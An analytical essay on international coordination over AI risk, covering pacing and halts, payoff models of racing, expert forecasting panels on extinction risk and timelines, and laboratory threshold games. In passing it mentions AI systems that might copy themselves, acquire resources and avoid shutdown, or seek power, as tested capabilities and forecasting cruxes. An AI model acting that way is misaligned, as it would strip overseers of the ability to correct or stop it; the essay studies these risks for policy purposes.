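# Coordinating on AI risk when its size, its timing and the prospects of alignment are uncertain

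## What would have to be agreed, and what is not known

Coordination on AI risk means that companies or governments competing to build advanced AI accept a common restraint because each fears what unrestrained development could do to everyone. The central concern is loss of control, in which developers build systems far more capable than people, fail to make them reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, and then cannot correct them. Alignment is the task of getting a system to pursue those intentions. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work, though they have no agreed definition of it.

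States have limited dangerous technologies before, but inspectors can count planes and missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI cannot be counted so easily. An agreement on superintelligence would also have to cover systems that do not yet exist. Its drafters would not know how likely these systems are to cause a disaster, when they will arrive, what would show that one is safe, or whether anybody can make one safe. Writers disagree about whether this uncertainty keeps rivals from agreeing or gives them their best reason to agree.

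### Forms of restraint, and who would have to accept them

The mildest form of coordination is sharing information. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Companies can also share information, as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did in November 2026 when it published internal measurements of its progress. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that these measurements show competitors more clearly where the company stands.

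Common tests are more demanding, because a developer whose model fails one has to respond. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named best practices for testing advanced models among the aims of the talks with China, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

Another option is to slow development, which people in the field now often call pacing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses that term only for government restrictions on what goes into development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. It does not count rules that make companies hold finished models back for longer while they test them, because those rules do not slow the growth of capabilities. The most demanding form of pacing is a halt, either for a fixed term or until the parties meet some condition. A leading company could lose its lead in a halt, whereas it would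 give up almost nothing by taking part in an incident channel.

Few parties may need to agree. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, names the heads of four companies who have all said that AI poses a huge and imminent risk (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), adds the leader of China, and asks what exactly stops them from settling the matter. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could regulate its own companies without an agreement with Beijing and probably keep its lead. It estimates that Chinese developers trail American ones by six to seven months, and would trail by 13 to 14 months if they could not follow closely behind.

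Part of the answer to Grace is in *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement in which 1,386 employees of leading AI developers wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow everyone together. Five people in a room could agree to be careful, but the unknowns would start to matter when they had to write down what they had agreed.

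### The unknowns, and the clauses they block

A party's estimate of the danger determines how much it would give up to avoid it, and estimates vary widely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites survey data from over 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster of the most serious kind, while the rest put it lower. This disagreement blocks agreement on penalties. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe if nobody coordinates, and that victory is worth at most one and a half times as much as the cooperative outcome. Under those assumptions, a state would need odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of winning before cheating looked rational. A state that puts the danger at 1% will cheat at worse odds, and a more worried partner will consider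 a sanction large enough to deter that state excessive, and a smaller one useless.

Uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive prevents agreement on when a treaty's duties should begin. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts systems capable of catastrophe "in the coming years or decades". Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and add that many now expect this within a decade. Governments are similarly divided. Foreign Policy's *Governments Can't Agree on What AI Actually Is* (2026) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who foresees a modest effect over decades, with Amodei, who expects nearly everything to be transformed in a very short time. A government that sides with Acemoglu has little reason to forgo twenty years of benefits by signing now, while one that sides with Amodei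 would see no value in a treaty with a ten-year phase-in.

Waiting for better evidence is also risky. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that some problems may need international action before the risks materialise, but that it is hard to prepare without an accepted account of how AI will develop. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that states have a legal duty of precaution, since scientific proof may come too late to be useful.

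Any restraint also needs a condition for ending it, which requires a definition of "safe". The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* instead proposes a series of capability thresholds, the first of which developers may pass once they show that they can monitor what their models are doing. A developer could meet that condition while scientists were still deeply divided. OpenAI also argues that a perfectly aligned system might still be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding, so achieving alignment would not settle what counts as safe.

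It is also unknown whether anyone can achieve alignment, which prevents the parties from settling how long a halt should last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a draft agreement for a halt, advises preparing for a long pause because experts differ on how hard alignment is. To the objection that a short pause might be enough because AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves, the paper responds that companies have published no detailed plans for this.

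The same dispute appears in the industry's own debate. Amodei has written of the risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate. Someone who shares Amodei's view can specify the number of years in the clause, while someone who shares Mowshowitz's would probably not want it to contain a number at all.

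The last obstacle is measurement, which is needed to set a trigger, the clause under which a duty begins once a model reaches a stated level. Pachocki's proposal is the most concrete so far. He would use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen, with lower values being better. On OpenAI's own data, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and strong abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8. Developers would agree on a value and not go below it until they could understand and monitor their models better.

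The same perplexity score means different things at different companies, because developers test on different data and a model that reasons step by step before answering gains ability with no change in its perplexity. Pachocki concedes both points in his post, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Microsoft's head of AI has objected that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, and Pachocki set no initial limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Even if every company respected a limit, it would not fully stop models from becoming more capable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that, among models whose developers publish the trained parameters, those of equal perplexity still grew more capable over time at 52% of the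 speed of the best models in that class. He doubts that the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

### Kinds of uncertainty

The word "uncertainty" covers several conditions, which affect a negotiation differently. Decision theorists use "risk" in a narrow sense, for situations like roulette, where the player knows every possible outcome and the probability of each. Nobody has that knowledge about superintelligence.

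The worse condition is usually called deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders "do not know or cannot agree on" the right model of how a system works, the probabilities of the key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. RAND, an American policy research institute, developed its methods to help people plan under such conditions. Whether the experts are ignorant or disagree may not matter much to a single planner, who has no reliable number to plan with in either case. The difference matters a great deal when two rivals are trying to strike a bargain, so negotiators have to separate the ignorance and disagreement that RAND's definition groups together.

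Parties share uncertainty when they are all unsure of the same thing to about the same degree, as Washington and Beijing would be if both thought the chance of disaster was somewhere between 5% and 20% and neither could narrow it down. They disagree when they assign different probabilities to the same event, each with some confidence. For example, Washington might say 5% and Beijing 20%, with neither thinking the other has seen something it missed. An outside observer who averaged the two opinions would get 12.5% in both situations and might suppose they were the same.

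Private information is a separate problem, in which one party knows something relevant to the bargain that the other does not, such as how capable its unreleased models are or what its safety tests found. OpenAI complains of this when it writes that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. Inspection or disclosure can solve this problem, at least in principle, but cannot resolve shared uncertainty, because no party has the missing information.

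### Two rival claims

On the pessimistic view, uncertainty gives each party a reason to wait or to defect. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* observes that experts disagree about what advanced AI will bring, that the disagreement may grow, and that it hinders collective action. Rendall and colleagues argue that because assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, governments are likely to disagree about the balance of power, and two sides may go to war each believing it has a good chance of winning. They draw on a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon on why rational states fight. Their subject is war, but the argument also applies to an AI race, because a government confident of winning has little reason to accept a draw.

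*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which two firms can sustain a safe pace under some conditions. Secrecy makes this harder, because if each firm's newest capabilities stay hidden for a while, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

The optimistic view is that uncertainty makes parties cautious and fair to one another, because none of them can count on winning. People who choose a rule before they know whom it will favour have reason to choose one they could live with in any position. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies this idea to AI, arguing that behind a "veil of uncertainty" all actors, including the current leaders, face expected losses from an uncoordinated race.

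Roussel and colleagues reach a related result with a formal model of two states that each choose to race or to pause. When the outcome of the contest is harder to predict, racing improves a state's chance of winning by less. In their model, a state that races alone against an equal rival wins 82% of the time when uncertainty is set low and 68% of the time when that setting is doubled. As the chance of winning falls, the threat of a less severe disaster is enough to make a pause rational.

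These claims conflict less than they seem to. The pessimists mostly describe parties who disagree or who hide things from each other, and the optimists describe parties who are unsure together. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this difference. In their model both states face the same cost of disaster, and they leave differing beliefs about that cost to future work. Besides the veil, *The Tragedy of Productivity* relies on the assumption that the probabilities of extreme harm given by a minority of researchers are roughly right. If they are, the expected loss is so large that racing would look bad even to a leader who was quite sure of winning.

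### A worked example

Rivals deciding whether to race may be in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint. In a coordination game, each side does best by matching the other's choice, whether that is restraint or racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) calls this second situation a trust dilemma and argues that a race to superintelligence is one. A promise to pause needs policing in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by breaking it. In a coordination game, each side has reason to keep the promise as long as it expects the other to do so.

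A small example with invented numbers shows how beliefs about danger decide which game two rivals are in. If both sides pause, each gets 0.4. If anyone races, there is a probability *p* of a disaster in which each side loses 5. As in the model of Roussel and colleagues, neither side gets a prize if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. A side that races alone is sure to win, and two equal racers each win half the time.

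A lone racer gains 1 with probability 1 − *p* and loses 5 with probability *p*, so its expected payoff is 1 − 6*p*. The rival that paused gains nothing if all goes well and loses 5 in a disaster, so its expected payoff is −5*p*. If both race, each gets half the prize if all goes well and loses 5 in a disaster, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5(1 − *p*) − 5*p*, or 0.5 − 5.5*p*.

| One side's expected payoff | Formula | *p* = 5% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 12.5% | *p* = 20% |
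|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses, rival pauses | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Races, rival pauses | 1 − 6*p* | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Pauses, rival races | −5*p* | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.625 | −1.00 |
| Both race | 0.5 − 5.5*p* | 0.225 | −0.05 | −0.1875 | −0.60 |

If both sides believe that *p* is 5%, they face a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival pauses, a side gets 0.70 by racing and 0.40 by pausing. If its rival races, it gets 0.225 by racing and −0.25 by pausing. Each side therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 0.225 when they could have had 0.40 by pausing.

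Now suppose that both are unsure whether *p* is 5% or 20%, think the two equally likely, and act on the average of 12.5%. Racing against a rival that pauses now pays only 0.25, less than the 0.40 from pausing with it. Racing is still the better reply to racing, at −0.1875 against −0.625. The rivals are in a coordination game, and a joint pause can hold without any police. The change comes at the break-even point where 1 − 6*p* equals 0.4, which is 10%. (If the disaster came on top of the prize instead of replacing it, the break-even point would be 12%, and the 12.5% case would come out the same way.)

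Finally, suppose one side puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%, and each knows the other's view. The confident side races whatever the other does, for the reasons already given. The worried side would pause if the other did, but because the other is certain to race, it expects −0.60 from racing and −1.00 from pausing, so it races too. The average estimate is still 12.5%, the same as when the two sides shared their uncertainty and could hold a pause.

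The example does not show that shared uncertainty is good in itself, because every payoff is linear in *p* and only the average matters. Two rivals who gave equal odds to 1% and 15% would act on 8% and be back in the prisoner's dilemma. If they could not assign probabilities at all (deep uncertainty), the result would depend on how cautious they were. Given a range of 5% to 20%, rivals who planned for the worst figure would be in a coordination game, while those who planned for the best would not.

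A coordination game also does not guarantee a pause. At a 12.5% risk, a side should pause only if it thinks the other is at least 74% likely to do the same. At a 20% risk, that threshold falls to 40%. If its rival's confidence is private information, a worried side may well think the rival is more than 40% likely to pause, and so pause alone while the rival keeps racing.

A treaty is still possible when the two sides disagree. Even the confident side prefers a joint pause, at 0.40, to the joint race it expects, at 0.225. It would sign a treaty if inspectors could catch cheating and the penalty exceeded the 0.30 it would gain by cheating. It would not keep an unenforced promise unless discussion first brought both sides to the same estimate, and that estimate was above 10%.

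## Expert panels that shared their evidence and still disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has tested whether discussion can bring two sides that disagree about AI risk to the same estimate. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median among superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events, was 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worry. Others thought the experts might be spending too much time with people who agreed with them.

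The Institute brought 22 people together for eight weeks in April and May 2023 for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and say in advance what evidence would change their own. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) explains how the participants were chosen. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The 11 members of the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the team expected them to put the probability of a catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, suggested the first candidates. Because the team picked people who disagreed, the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

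All 22 participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covered extinction and a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk. Everyone argued on a private forum and had a call every two weeks with a member of the other group, in which each summarised the other's position. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

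| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the end, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate of the risk than the least worried member of the concerned group. Nearly all the movement came from six concerned participants who lowered their estimates. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, so the news had influenced them much more than their opponents' arguments.

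The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the researchers proposed about 250. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average shrink the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

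The figure is so small partly because it averages over both possible answers. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who starts at 1%, thinks a "yes" to an informative question is 20% likely, and would move to 3.37% on a "yes" and 0.41% on a "no". A "yes" would more than triple this person's estimate but still leave it far below 20%. If the participants correctly predicted how they would change their estimates, a government that delayed a treaty until the evidence of 2030 came in would find almost all of the disagreement remaining.

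### Why so little converged

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. They also differed little on whether powerful AI is coming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

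The two groups disagreed about what would happen afterwards, and how fast. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. But the sceptics spread that risk across the whole millennium, while the concerned group put most of it before 2100. The two groups could therefore agree on a description of the danger and still want different treaties, because a sceptic would expect little of the danger to fall within a treaty's lifetime.

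The two groups' dates rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fate of less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Neither starting point is a claim about AI that an experiment could test.

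The groups also set different burdens of proof. The concerned participants were willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, but the sceptics distrusted such arguments and wanted demonstrations. As a result, evidence that resolved one group's doubts would often not affect the other's. Results in alignment research would do most to move the concerned group, while the sceptics would respond to new lethal technologies or to AI systems caught seeking power in harmful ways.

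This looks like disagreement in the strict sense, but the participants were less sure of themselves than the medians suggest. Many stressed that nobody can forecast so far ahead with confidence, and one called their own figure a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate". The Institute's later and larger project, a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and superforecasters, gives a rough idea of the balance between uncertainty and disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. Two governments advised by such people would probably be unsure of their own forecasts and also disagree with each other.

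The sceptics did not find their low numbers reassuring. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought the right policy was the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. In the worked example above, where a disaster was five times as bad for each side as winning was good, rivals at 1% would race and rivals at 25% could hold a pause. But rivals with different estimates can also keep a pause, as long as both estimates are above the break-even probability, which falls as the loss grows. If a disaster is *L* times as bad as winning is good, the break-even probability is 0.6/(1 + *L*), which comes to 1% when *L* is 59. For it to fall to the sceptics' final median of 0.12%, *L* would have to be about 500, and a government might not weigh a catastrophe that heavily against victory.

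### Current estimates of the danger

Public argument about these numbers intensified in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Estimates from larger groups range from far below 10% to far above it, depending on who answers and what counts as a disaster.

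AI Impacts, the research project that Grace leads, surveys people who have published at the main AI conferences and journals. In 2023, according to its *FAQ*, the median answer was a 5% chance of something like human extinction on most versions of the question and 10% on one. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the next survey, from 2024. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reproduces a figure from December 2024, apparently from that survey, in which the median researcher put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 10%. A quarter put it at 1% or less, and a quarter at 25% or more. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

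The Institute's panel is much less worried, putting the chance of a catastrophe involving AI at only 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports these figures and contrasts them with Amodei's 25%. Yet a different group of 272 experts judged 18 out of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual. The results differ largely because of how "catastrophic" is defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the second result, defines it as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a purely financial disaster would qualify. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the panel's members also think some major harm from AI is more likely than not by 2050.

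Like the participants in the adversarial collaboration, the 272 experts read one another's reasoning. Their Delphi study had them rate each risk anonymously, then revise their answers in light of what they had read. After three rounds, they still had no common list of priorities. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that weapons and cyberattacks, the risk experts most often placed in their top three, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists.

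Who is asked can matter even more than the definition. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before a talk on the subject, using a question adapted from the 2023 survey. The audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. The wording and date differed, and people who attend such an event are not a random sample. The advisers a government chooses to consult are not a random sample either.

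### Current estimates of timing

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that they do, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

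People can easily leave out the condition when they quote the date. Someone who agreed with both of the median expert's answers would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of one half) and a 20% chance by 2039. The question is also about what panelists will say, which may lag behind what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute had itself presented some predictions about panelists' future opinions as probabilities of the events themselves, and it revised its first report on the panel and *Introducing LEAP* after critics noticed.

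The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a narrower milestone called the Automated Coder. A system qualifies if the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The group's model estimates how much computing such a system would need, starting from METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group moved its expected dates slightly earlier, and its members felt somewhat more confident in them.

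Since the Automated Coder involves one occupation at one company and the Institute's AGI involves all office work at a competitive price, a person could consistently expect the first in 2028 and the second in 2050. In the 2023 survey of researchers, wording alone shifted the forecast by 69 years. Respondents gave even odds by 2047, as mentioned earlier, that machines would outperform people at tasks, but the same respondents gave even odds only by 2116 that machines could fully automate every occupation. Two negotiators who each cited one of these dates might think they disagreed about timing, even though both dates came from the same survey.

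### How earlier forecasts fared

Most of the forecasts that can be checked so far predicted slower progress than occurred. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the surveyed researchers moved their dates forward by 13 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations.

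The panel's newer forecasts also quickly became outdated. In April and May 2026, its experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

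These misses are a reason to distrust forecasts that AI capabilities will arrive late. They do much less to settle the dispute over danger, because experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about the near future of AI while disagreeing about extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues' participants also agreed on whether capable AI would exist but disagreed about what it would do. The Institute leaves open how far to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 prove right.

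Events seem to narrow some disagreements that argument did not. In 2025 and again in 2026, panelists rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040, using a ten-level scale whose top level is a change comparable to the rise of the human species. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap in nine months. The scale measures impact, good or bad, so the narrower gap doesn't show agreement about risk, but it fits the sceptics' description of what would persuade them.

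### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not act on probabilities of extinction. They first made the case in 2024 and republished it in 2026 as Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster has three ways to convince a doubter. The first is to count past cases, as a car insurer does, but no past case resembles losing control of a superintelligence. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that most evidence that such judgement is reliable comes from geopolitical questions no more than two years ahead.

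They also object on grounds of legitimacy, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and a number without a method behind it does not provide one. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes a related demand in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that a scientific claim should be open to disproof. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that nobody can score a forecast of human extinction by waiting to see whether it comes true.

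Harford also describes a partial remedy. The Institute now has AI models forecast disasters of increasing severity, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of a tenth of humanity. People can check the forecasts for the smaller disasters. A good record on those would be some evidence of the models' skill, but it would extend to the largest disasters only if they arise in the same way as small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say the theory that could establish this is missing.

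The better reply is that a government cannot avoid judging the risk by refusing to put a number on it. A government that lets development continue is betting that the danger is small, and no validated method supports that bet either. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that concrete evidence may come too late, but they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. The sceptics and the concerned group also disagreed over who bears that burden. Some people seem able to settle on a policy without settling how large the risk is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

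Even a rigorous low estimate can mislead if it assumes that AI will be regulated. A reader of Hanania's article pointed out that some optimists may expect governments to restrain AI in time. The three concerned participants who lowered their figures because regulation looked more likely were reasoning the same way, and it would be circular to cite their lower figures as evidence that regulation is unnecessary. A negotiator needs to know how great the danger would be without an agreement, and few of these surveys include that question.

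Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should infer the true probability from these surveys. Averaging 0.12% and 20% does not bring anyone closer to it, so it would be a mistake to set a treaty's penalties by such an average. But negotiators can use the figures even if they are inaccurate. A rival decides whether to race based on its beliefs, well founded or not, and the surveys are good evidence that informed people believe very different things.

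### What a person's dates imply for what they will sign

Two negotiators at the end of 2026 might agree on how dangerous advanced AI would be and disagree only about when it will arrive. One expects AI to automate AI research in 2028, while the other expects AGI in 2050 and, like the median expert, gives it about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039.

The first negotiator has about two years. She would sign a crude agreement now, even one with weak inspection, because a better one that took five years to negotiate would come too late. She would sacrifice a lot for a two-year halt, since she thinks it would come exactly when it was needed. The second negotiator sees the same halt as a waste, because it would stop useful work when little danger was due and might use up the political support for a later halt. He would prefer to fund alignment research and build an inspection system that works, and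 he has time to insist on good definitions.

A duty that begins at a stated capability rather than on a stated date could suit them both. She would value it because she expects it to apply within two years, and he could readily accept it because he expects it not to apply for decades. Their disagreement about timing makes a bargain easier, as it does when two people bet, whereas the disagreement about danger in the earlier example destroyed one. But the bargain is fragile. If she is right, the duty will take effect in 2028, and a government that signed because it expected no obligations before mid-century will have a strong reason to argue that the stated capability has not really been reached.

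## Laboratory games about avoiding a catastrophe at an unknown threshold

If a duty begins at a stated capability, someone has to choose that capability. Ideally it would be just below the danger threshold, the level beyond which catastrophe becomes possible or likely, but nobody knows where that threshold is. Climate negotiators have the same problem with tipping points, such as the amount of warming at which an ice sheet collapses, and economists have built laboratory games to study how people behave when they face one. Every player gets the same information about the threshold, so the games isolate the effect of shared uncertainty. Their results count against the idea that shared uncertainty helps rivals cooperate.

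### The 2012 experiment

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) compared uncertainty about how bad a disaster would be with uncertainty about how much effort it would take to avoid it. Their follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), describes the rules in more detail and reuses two of the original treatments.

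The players were students in anonymous groups of ten. Each could give up to 20 poker chips to a common pool. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. The experimenters gave each player the €11 needed to buy all 20. Each player received €0.05 for every chip in the pool, but if the pool held fewer chips than a threshold, every player lost €15. Players also received €20 that they could not spend on chips, so nobody could lose their own money. The instructions did not mention the climate.

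In the simplest version, the threshold was 150 chips, so a fair share for each of the ten players was 15. If everyone gave 15, each player ended the game with €12.50. If nobody gave anything, each ended with a loss of €4. Before choosing, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution. Everyone saw these non-binding figures, and then all the players chose their actual contributions simultaneously, in a single round.

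Barrett and Dannenberg varied whether the players were certain of the size of the loss, the threshold, both, or neither. When the players knew both, eight groups out of ten avoided the disaster. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did little to reduce cooperation. But when the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely, nine groups out of ten gave so little that disaster was certain, and the tenth still faced a 93% chance of it.

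### Why only one kind of uncertainty did damage

Suppose the threshold is 150 and nine players give 15 chips each. If the tenth player gives 14, holding back one expensive chip, she saves €1 but forgoes the €0.05 it would have earned her, a net gain of €0.95. But the pool then reaches only 149, and she loses €15. Holding back all 15 chips would gain her only €5.25, so any loss larger than that is enough to give her a reason to contribute them all.

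It therefore matters little whether she knows how large the loss will be. A player who weighs the odds acts on the average loss, and an average of €15 is far more than she could save. In the worked example of two AI rivals, too, only the average estimate of the danger affected their choices.

An uncertain threshold changes the effect of withholding a single chip. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200, stopping one chip short of 200 raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. Withholding that chip adds €0.15 to the player's expected loss but saves her €0.95, so she will withhold it, and then the next one for the same reason.

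Barrett and Dannenberg generalize this into a condition for full cooperation. Let *X* be the loss, *R* the width of the range in which the threshold might lie, *c* the cost of an expensive chip and *b* the benefit the giver gets back from it. Each chip a player withholds adds *X*/*R* to her expected loss and saves her *c* − *b*. Full cooperation can sustain itself only if *X*/*R* is at least *c* − *b*, so *R* can be at most *X*/(*c* − *b*). In the experiment, this limit is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

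The players are in a coordination game when the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15.8 chips, and in a prisoner's dilemma when it is wider. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, the group would do better if the players contributed enough to reach the top of the range. With a range of 100 to 200, an expensive chip costs €1 and returns €2 to the ten players as a group, €0.50 in direct payments and €1.50 in reduced expected losses. But the player who buys it gets only €0.20 of that.

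### The test of the dividing line

The formula predicts that cooperation will survive a range of ten chips and fail at a range of 20. In 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg tested this by adding three ranges to the two they already had, all centred on 150, with ten groups of ten players for each range.

| Threshold | Expected loss from one missing chip | Average proposal for the group | Average pledges, group total | Average chips given, group total | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Disaster avoided? |
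|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 98% | By 8 groups of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 158 | 151 | 154 | 80% | For certain by 4 groups; the other 6 had a 30% to 80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 161 | 151 | 117 | 55% | By none |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 163 | 154 | 113 | 46% | By none |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 18% | By none for certain; 1 group had a 7% chance |

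Contributions fell sharply at the point the formula predicted. Widening the range of possible thresholds by ten chips, from 145–155 to 140–160, cut the average pool by almost a quarter, and no group facing the wider range reached even the lowest possible threshold. Widening the range by another ten chips made almost no difference.

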